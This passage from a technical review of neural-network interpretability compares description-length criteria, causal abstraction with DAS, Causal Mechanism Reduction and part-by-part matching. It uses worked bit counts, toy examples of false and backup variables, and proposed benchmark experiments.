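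Gauderis and colleagues reply that none of their formal results assume explanatory optimism. If the conjecture fails for some model, they argue, compression under a comonotonic code will fail too, and the lack of a successful refinement will show the problem. The first claim is right, because the theorem is conditional. The second helps only someone who already has a comonotonic code, because compression with an ordinary code can succeed and produce parts that nobody understands. A failed search is also ambiguous, because it may have missed a good refinement.

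Their other reply is that readers who don't want to treat optimism as a belief can use a luckiness function, which comes from the MDL literature and lets an analyst favour some hypotheses without claiming that they are more probable. If the optimism is wrong, the code uses some extra bits but keeps its worst-case guarantees. Those guarantees cover only the number of bits, so they don't rule out an explanation that is short but incomprehensible.

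They accept that ordinary description length models people poorly, because it assumes unlimited computing power. A zip file, for example, is a short description only for a reader who can unpack it. They mention a possible replacement, epiplexity, which measures how much structure an observer with limited computing power can extract. In an extended abstract on computational creativity, Gauderis and colleagues also ask whether what counts as interpretable depends on the observer's computing capacity.

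### What compositional sparsity guarantees

Splitting boxes into simpler ones is useful only if the diagram stays small enough to follow. Gauderis and colleagues expect it to, because of a theorem in *Position: A Theory of Deep Learning Must Include Compositional Sparsity* (Danhofer, D'Ascenzo and colleagues, 2025): every function that a computer can calculate in polynomial time is compositionally sparse. A function of d inputs is compositionally sparse if it can be built from simpler functions that each read at most a small, fixed number of variables, and the number of these simpler functions grows only polynomially with d. The proof translates the computation into a circuit of logic gates, each with only a few inputs.

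This rules out an exponentially large diagram, but one of polynomial size can still be far too long to read. It also does not guarantee meaningful gates or a unique decomposition. A neural network's own arithmetic satisfies the definition, since it consists of additions and multiplications that each take one or two inputs. Written this way, the 4 × 64 matrix in the classifier becomes 256 multiplications and 252 additions. At 16 bits each, those 508 boxes take 8,128 bits, not counting wires or weights, compared with 2,096 bits for the matrix as one box. Sparse parts can therefore make the total description several times longer.

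Danhofer and colleagues also note that a sparse decomposition can exist without being easy to find. Under a standard assumption in cryptography, no efficient algorithm can learn every small circuit from examples of its inputs and outputs. This result applies only partly to interpretability, because researchers can also read a network's weights and intervene on its activations. Some special classes of functions are easy to learn, and access to intermediate results generally makes learning much easier. But the theorem that a sparse decomposition exists doesn't provide a way to find it, or a reason to think that the one a network uses is the shortest.

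### The lack of a test on a trained language model

*From Mechanistic to Compositional Interpretability* contains no experiment. Its only numbers are the bit counts for the classifier, and Gauderis and colleagues chose that model's structure themselves. They explain why existing methods that look for sparse or simple parts might produce understandable results, but do not show that minimising their measure on a trained language model gives better explanations than those methods do.

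They list automation as future work and suggest tensor networks, which express a function as products of arrays and are easier to take apart exactly than ordinary neural networks. In early work, *Introducing χ-nets*, several of the same researchers (Dooms, Gauderis and colleagues, 2025) combined tensor networks with neural networks and looked for the most important directions in each layer, taking the rest of the network into account. In a model trained on handwritten digits, these directions looked like prototypical digits. Their project's website, CompInterp (2025), described the extension to transformers as work in progress.

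## Combining causal tests with description length

Many explanations of a network can pass the same causal test, and the shortest description can leave out steps that the network performs. A combined criterion would accept only explanations that correctly predict the effects of interventions, and then prefer the shortest of them. Gauderis and colleagues list this combination as future work. Méloux and colleagues found that description length was one of the measures that proved unreliable in their benchmark. But their own Causal Abstraction Error does not account for simplicity, and they say that a sufficiently contrived map could still pass it.

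Two papers go beyond proposals. *Causal and Compositional Abstraction* (Lorenz and Tull, 2026) proves when an explanation can match a network part by part. *Causal Mechanism Reduction* (Asiaee, 2026) shrinks networks and then tests the smaller versions with interventions.

| Approach | Proposed by | Proved | Tried |
|---|---|---|---|
| Measure error on intervened runs as well as natural ones | Gauderis and colleagues | nothing about the combination | the causal error alone, without counting bits |
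| Compress first, then test the resulting algorithm with DAS | Gauderis and colleagues | nothing yet | no experiment |
| Count the bits in the alignment map | analogy with probes | that unrestricted maps fit any algorithm | on probes only |
| Match the network part by part | Lorenz and Tull | the exact conditions for a match | small worked examples |
| Fix the map and shrink the network | Asiaee | a lower limit on IIA | image classifiers |

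### Measuring error on intervened runs

The simplest combination keeps the goal of a short description and changes where the researcher measures its error. The task is then to find

the smallest L(explanation) with error ≤ ε on natural and intervened runs

The framework of Gauderis and colleagues already allows this choice of error.

The animal-and-colour classifier from the previous section shows why natural runs are not enough. Suppose every dog in the test data is brown and every cat is white. One colour box computes the colour from the hidden state it shares with the animal pathway, and another computes it from its own input features. The two boxes have the same output on every natural run. If an experimenter combines a cat's hidden state with a dog's colour features, the first box outputs "white" and the second outputs "brown".

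The error also depends on the set of interventions the experimenter allows, which Joshi and colleagues call the intervention class. An explanation can be accurate when the experimenter swaps the hidden state but inaccurate when they swap single neurons, so a description length means little unless the paper also states the intervention class.

### The classifier's wire as an illustration

The numbers in this example are illustrative, not published. Cutting the wire from the shared hidden state to the colour box shortens the classifier's description by 80 bits, 16 for the wire and 64 for its eight weights. Suppose those weights are small but not zero, so the wire has a slight effect.

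An experimenter tests the cut with 1,000 trials, each time replacing the hidden state on a base input with its value on a source input and recording whether the colour answer changes. The cut diagram predicts that the answer will never change, while the original diagram predicts every result exactly.

If k answers change, the cut diagram needs a list of exceptions. Stating k takes log₂(1001) bits, because k can be anything from 0 to 1,000. Naming the trials takes log₂ C(1000, k) bits, where C(1000, k) is the number of ways to choose k trials out of 1,000. There are only two colours, so the list doesn't have to give the new answers. The total is

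log₂(1001) + log₂ C(1000, k)

which comes to 74 bits for k = 8 and 81 bits for k = 9. The cut therefore pays for itself with up to eight changed answers but not with nine. (It would also pay if nearly all the answers changed, because a short list could then name the ones that did not.)

The cutoff depends heavily on the number of trials:

| Trials | Most changed answers for which the cut still pays | Share of trials |
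|---|---|---|
| 50 | any number | up to 100% |
| 100 | 22 | 22% |
| 1,000 | 8 | 0.8% |
| 10,000 | 5 | 0.05% |
| 1,000,000 | 3 | 0.0003% |

For the same network, the number of trials can determine whether cutting or keeping a wire gives the shorter total description. Suppose swapping the hidden state changes the colour answer 0.5% of the time. In 1,000 trials we would expect about 5 exceptions, which take 53 bits to list, so cutting the wire gives the shorter total. In 10,000 trials we would expect about 50 exceptions, which take 463 bits, so keeping the wire gives the shorter total.

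This behaviour makes sense when scientists collect data about the world, because more data can justify a more detailed hypothesis. But here the researcher already knows the network's weights and can generate as many trials as they like. With enough trials, minimising the sum will restore any wire that has an effect, however small.

A fixed error limit avoids this. Gauderis and colleagues choose a fixed limit over the sum because the network's exact description is available and contains no noise. Suppose the researcher accepts wrong predictions in at most 1% of swaps and takes the shortest diagram that meets this limit. With 5 wrong predictions in 1,000 swaps, the 95% upper confidence limit on the true rate is 1.05%, so the evidence is slightly too weak to justify the cut. With 50 in 10,000, the upper limit is 0.63%, and the cut passes. More swaps make the estimate more precise without changing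 the error limit.

Someone still has to choose the limit. The 0.5% of swaps that fail may be unimportant, or they may all involve the one kind of input the researcher most needs to understand.

### Compressing first and testing afterwards

Causal abstraction starts from an algorithm that somebody has already thought of, as with the four candidates for Alpaca. Gauderis and colleagues suggest that compression could supply the candidates for DAS instead. They do not spell out a procedure, but one could look like this:

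1. Rewrite the network as simpler parts, keeping its behaviour within the error limit.
2. Read a candidate algorithm from the new wiring, including which variables it has and what each depends on.
3. Use DAS to look for those variables in the original network.
4. Test the alignment on new inputs and reject the algorithm if the interventions do not have the predicted effects.

In the classifier, the cut diagram suggests an algorithm in which colour depends only on the third group of features. Swapping the hidden state then tests that claim in the original network.

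An advantage of this approach is that a short description alone can't get an algorithm accepted, because the code only decides which algorithms to test. If the code assigns the wrong number of bits to a wire, the researcher may waste time on poor candidates. However, compression may never suggest the right algorithm, and DAS may confirm a wrong one.

Those two failures could also occur together. Sutter and colleagues speculate that sparse autoencoders could learn to merge the two unrelated directions behind a parasite feature into a single feature. If so, compression might produce a false variable that would then pass the DAS test, and DAS would be a less independent check than it appears.

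Stochastic parameter decomposition already includes some causal testing in the compression step, but randomly removing parts does not test whether the remaining parts follow a particular algorithm.

### Counting the bits in the alignment map

Because an unrestricted map can fit any algorithm to any network, Sutter and colleagues conclude that without the assumption of linearity there is no principled way to balance a map's complexity against its accuracy. Description length offers an exchange rate. One would compare alignments by

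L(algorithm) + L(map) + L(exceptions)

so that moving work from the algorithm into the map no longer makes it free.

Here are some illustrative prices for GPT-2 small, whose residual stream has 768 numbers at each position, at 8 bits per number:

| What the map contains | Bits |
|---|---|
| The index of one coordinate | 10 |
| One direction, used for both reading and writing | 6,136 |
| One direction for reading and another for writing | 12,272 |
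| A table of yes-or-no answers for a million interventions | 1,000,000 |

A rotation that isolates one variable needs only one direction, which takes 767 numbers rather than 768 because its length is fixed. A general linear map can read along one direction and write along another, so it needs twice as many numbers.

A table of answers takes as many bits as the results it predicts, so it explains nothing. The description-length penalty is most effective in this case. The maps that fitted the IOI algorithm to untrained Pythia models were probably close to such tables, since they failed on new names.

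Sometimes, though, a large map learns a general rule, as the one for the untrained equality network probably did. Half the answers are yes, so encoding each answer takes 1 bit without a map, but only 0.72 bits with a map that is right 80% of the time, as that one was, approximately. A map with 100,000 weights of 8 bits each takes 800,000 bits to encode, so it would shorten the total description only after about 2.9 million trials. Whether the map shortens the description again depends on the number of trials, even though the network has learned nothing.

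A better comparison would fix the required IIA and look for the smallest map that reaches it, once in the trained network and once in an untrained copy. The Pythia experiments suggest this would work, since small maps reached perfect IIA only late in training. If the untrained copy needs a much larger map, the trained network has learned some of the computation that the map would otherwise have to perform. Sutter and colleagues varied the size of their maps but did not measure that size in bits.

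### Causal Mechanism Reduction

Another way to prevent a map from performing the computation attributed to the network is to avoid training a map. Asiaee's method, Causal Mechanism Reduction (CMR), keeps some of a layer's units and replaces each of the others with a constant or a linear function of the kept units. The kept units are the variables of the simpler model, so each variable's location is known in advance.

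The replacement produces a smaller, ordinary network. If the next layer adds 3 times a unit's value and CMR replaces that unit with the constant 2, an experimenter can remove the unit and add 6 to the next layer's bias. The experimenter can then make the same interchange intervention on the kept units in both networks and compare the outputs.

To decide which units to remove, the main version of CMR scores each unit j by

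variance of unit j × (length of its outgoing weight vector)²

When the output layer reads the units directly, this equals the average squared change in the logits from replacing the unit with its mean. CMR removes the units with the lowest scores.

Asiaee also proves a link between the change in logits and IIA. Let D be the average squared difference between the two networks' logits under the interventions, added up over the possible answers. If the original network's top answer always leads the runner-up by at least γ, then

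IIA ≥ 1 − 4D/γ²

For example, if the lead is at least 2 and D = 0.1, IIA is at least 90%. The bound weakens quickly for inputs where the lead is close to zero, because a tiny change in the logits can then change the answer.

In one experiment, Asiaee reduced a 256-unit layer in a small network that sorts images into ten classes. Each test used 2,000 random interventions in which every kept unit had a 50% chance of being swapped. The table gives the average IIA:

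| How the method chooses or replaces units | 75% kept | 50% kept | 25% kept |
|---|---|---|---|
| CMR's main score | 0.858 | 0.675 | 0.483 |
| Variance alone | 0.850 | 0.666 | 0.456 |
| Constants fitted to the network's loss | 0.720 | 0.582 | 0.455 |
| Linear formulas | 0.388 | 0.282 | 0.217 |
| Random choice | 0.723 | 0.538 | 0.378 |

CMR's advantage over variance alone was not statistically significant in Asiaee's comparisons. The linear formulas are more flexible than constants but did worse than a random choice of units. Asiaee thinks they can overfit the data used to choose them. Even the best method, after removing half the units, produced a model that differed from the original network on almost a third of interventions, so these smaller models are rough abstractions.

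A second test separated the scores much more clearly. In a ReLU network, multiplying a unit's value by a positive number and dividing its outgoing weights by the same number leaves every output unchanged. Asiaee rescaled the units at random by factors from 0.01 to 100 and chose half of them again. CMR's main score picked the same units as before. Choosing by variance gave an average overlap (Jaccard index) of 0.346 with the original choice, about the same as choosing at random. In this setting, CMR's IIA was 0.131 higher than that of choosing by variance.

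These differences would not have shown up in accuracy after further training. Asiaee removed up to three-quarters of the hidden units from the last MLP of a small image transformer, then retrained it. Every method finished within 0.7 percentage points of the original accuracy of 84.62%, and the best single result, 85.30%, came from removing units at random.

CMR is designed to limit the damage for a fixed number of units, and it doesn't count bits. Gauderis and colleagues would instead look for the shortest description at a fixed level of damage. The rescaling test would be useful for their approach too, because a code that uses more bits for larger weights can give different lengths to two networks that compute exactly the same thing, and so lead us to choose different explanations of them.

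The method also leaves most of the interpretation undone. It treats each unit as a separate variable, so it cannot find a variable spread across several neurons. It doesn't label the units it keeps, so a person still has to work out what they represent. It did, however, recover the known structure of a small Boolean circuit in a check.

### Matching the network part by part

Ordinary causal abstraction compares the results of interventions on two whole models. Lorenz and Tull define a stricter relation, component-level abstraction, that also compares their parts. Every part of the simpler model must correspond to a piece of the network's wiring diagram, and for each part

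translate(network piece(inputs)) = simple part(translate(inputs))

Running a piece of the network and then translating its output must give the same value as translating its inputs and then running the corresponding simple part. Replacing every simple part with its piece of the network must also reproduce the network's wiring diagram, including when an intervention cuts into it. The relation is strict if both models use the same values, so that no translation is needed. Gauderis and colleagues say their refinements fit this strict case.

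Lorenz and Tull prove when a constructive abstraction, which gives each variable of the simpler model its own group of network variables, also matches the network part by part. For deterministic models such as neural networks, the condition is that, for any variable X of the simpler model, every path from another variable's group into X's group passes through the groups of X's parents.

If all eight of the wire's weights are set to zero, interventions on the animal features never change the colour. This matches the simpler model, in which colour depends only on the third group of features, so the ordinary abstraction holds. But the diagram still contains the wire, which leaves a path from the animal features through the shared hidden state to the colour scores that avoids the third group. The part-by-part match therefore fails until someone removes the wire from the diagram.

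In a transformer, the residual stream creates paths around almost every component, so a proposed algorithm with only a few variables will often fail this condition. The researcher could add the missing paths to the algorithm, or show that they have no effect and delete them. Lorenz and Tull leave open whether the abstractions that matter in practice usually meet the condition.

They also find that, for a broad class of models, one can define this kind of abstraction without mentioning interventions, because each part has to match on all of its possible inputs, including combinations that never occur in a natural run. A researcher could therefore check the parts one at a time, but would have to cover far more than the activations in a dataset.

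An explanation can match part by part and still be incomplete. The two-box diagram from the previous section matches because its single animal box corresponds to two of the original boxes together, but it omits the hidden state between those two.

### False variables at the same price

Penalizing description length does not help reject a false variable that needs no more bits than a real one. In GPT-2 small, a rotation takes 6,136 bits to describe whether or not the network uses the variable it isolates. A false variable that needs separate directions for reading and writing takes another 6,136 bits. If using separate directions raises IIA from chance to 100% on yes-or-no answers, it saves one bit per trial, which offsets the added length after 6,136 trials.

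A toy version of two-digit addition shows how hard it is to exclude such cases. Suppose a layer stores the final answer s, which later layers print, and a separate record c of whether the sum needed a carry, which later layers ignore. The network doesn't use c, but a researcher re-expresses the layer with the coordinates

c and r = s − 10c

For 27 + 64, the carry c is 1 and the sum s is 91, so r = s − 10c = 81. For 18 + 11, c is 0. Copying that 0 into the first sum while keeping r at 81 gives s = r + 10c = 81, as the usual carry algorithm predicts.

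Matching part by part does not rule this out. In the new coordinates, r is the answer without the carry, and the last step computes r + 10c. Every part of the carry algorithm has a counterpart that behaves correctly. The match fails only in the original coordinates, where no path leads from c to the output. The result therefore depends on which changes of coordinates the researcher allows, as it does in ordinary causal abstraction.

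Defining r as s − 7c works equally well and takes the same number of bits. The same swap then gives 84, so the "carry" appears to be worth 7. Sutter and colleagues found variables of this kind in Llama. A dictionary of human concepts could help, since "the answer without the carry" is easy to describe and 84 has no obvious meaning in this sum. But this only counts against the carry of 7, because a false carry of 10 would have the same dictionary entry as a real one.

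Such false variables do not seem limited to arithmetic and grammar. In another experiment, Sutter and colleagues controlled the sentiment a model assigned to a sentence through a variable for whether the sentence was about food or entertainment, although the sentiment actually depended on the adjectives.

Fixing the coordinates in advance, as CMR does, would exclude the false carry, but also a real variable that the network stores across several neurons. Deleting c while leaving s alone would show that the toy network doesn't need c, but in a real network other parts may compensate for a deletion.

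### Backup parts that lengthen a true explanation

Redundancy creates the opposite problem, because a true explanation needs extra bits to describe parts that rarely affect the output. The earlier toy network computes S AND (A OR B), and all three components are on for a normal input. The explanation "S AND A" is shorter and gives the right output on every normal run. It gives the wrong output only if S and B are on while A is off.

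Suppose each trial switches off every component independently with probability q. The short explanation then fails with probability q(1 − q)²:

| Chance of switching off each component | Error of "S AND A" | Meets a 1% limit? |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0.98% | yes |
| 10% | 8.1% | no |
| 50% | 12.5% | no |

With rare interventions, the shortest acceptable explanation omits B. With more frequent ones, it has to include B. Nothing about the network has changed.

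In the IOI circuit, some backup heads compensate mainly when all three name movers are switched off. If an experimenter switched off each head independently with a probability of 10%, all three would be off in only one trial in a thousand. An explanation that left out these backups could be completely wrong in those trials and still lose only 0.1 percentage points of average accuracy. To find the backups, the experimenter would need to set a separate error limit for interventions that switch off all three name movers, or search for the interventions that cause the largest errors.

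Leaving out B is reasonable if the aim is to explain what happens on normal inputs, but it is a serious mistake if someone plans to remove a behaviour by switching off A, because B will keep the behaviour going. The error limit therefore needs to cover the interventions people expect to make when using the explanation.

### Experiments that could decide between the approaches

To compare these approaches, researchers need networks whose mechanisms they already know, such as Tracr models and the other systems in the benchmark by Méloux and colleagues. The following experiments would test each approach where it is most likely to fail:

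| Network | Comparison | What the result would show |
|---|---|---|
| Two compiled transformers with the same outputs but different algorithms | choose the shortest explanation with error measured on natural runs only, then on intervened runs too | whether the interventions lead to the right algorithm in both networks |
| A transformer compiled from a program that the experimenters do not know | DAS on algorithms proposed by compression, and DAS on algorithms proposed by people | whether compression finds the right algorithm in fewer attempts |
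| Trained and untrained copies of one network | the smallest map that reaches a fixed IIA for a true algorithm and for several false ones | whether training reduces the map size only for the true algorithm |
| A network with an unused copy of a real variable | part-by-part matching in fixed coordinates and in learned ones | how much freedom in the coordinates lets the unused copy pass |
| A network with a backup that acts in a known share of cases | average error limits and separate limits for each type of intervention | how rare a backup can be before the shortest explanation omits it |

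The experiment with trained and untrained copies is the most important one for deciding whether to penalize maps by their length in bits. If false algorithms that use the same information also need much smaller maps after training, a map's length would be evidence that the network has learned something relevant, but not evidence of which algorithm it follows.

A comparison should test all methods under the same error limit, on interventions that none of them used in training. Experimenters should also repeat each test after rescaling the units, since a method whose answer then changes is sensitive to the network's parameterization. The existing benchmark would need more systems with redundant parts.
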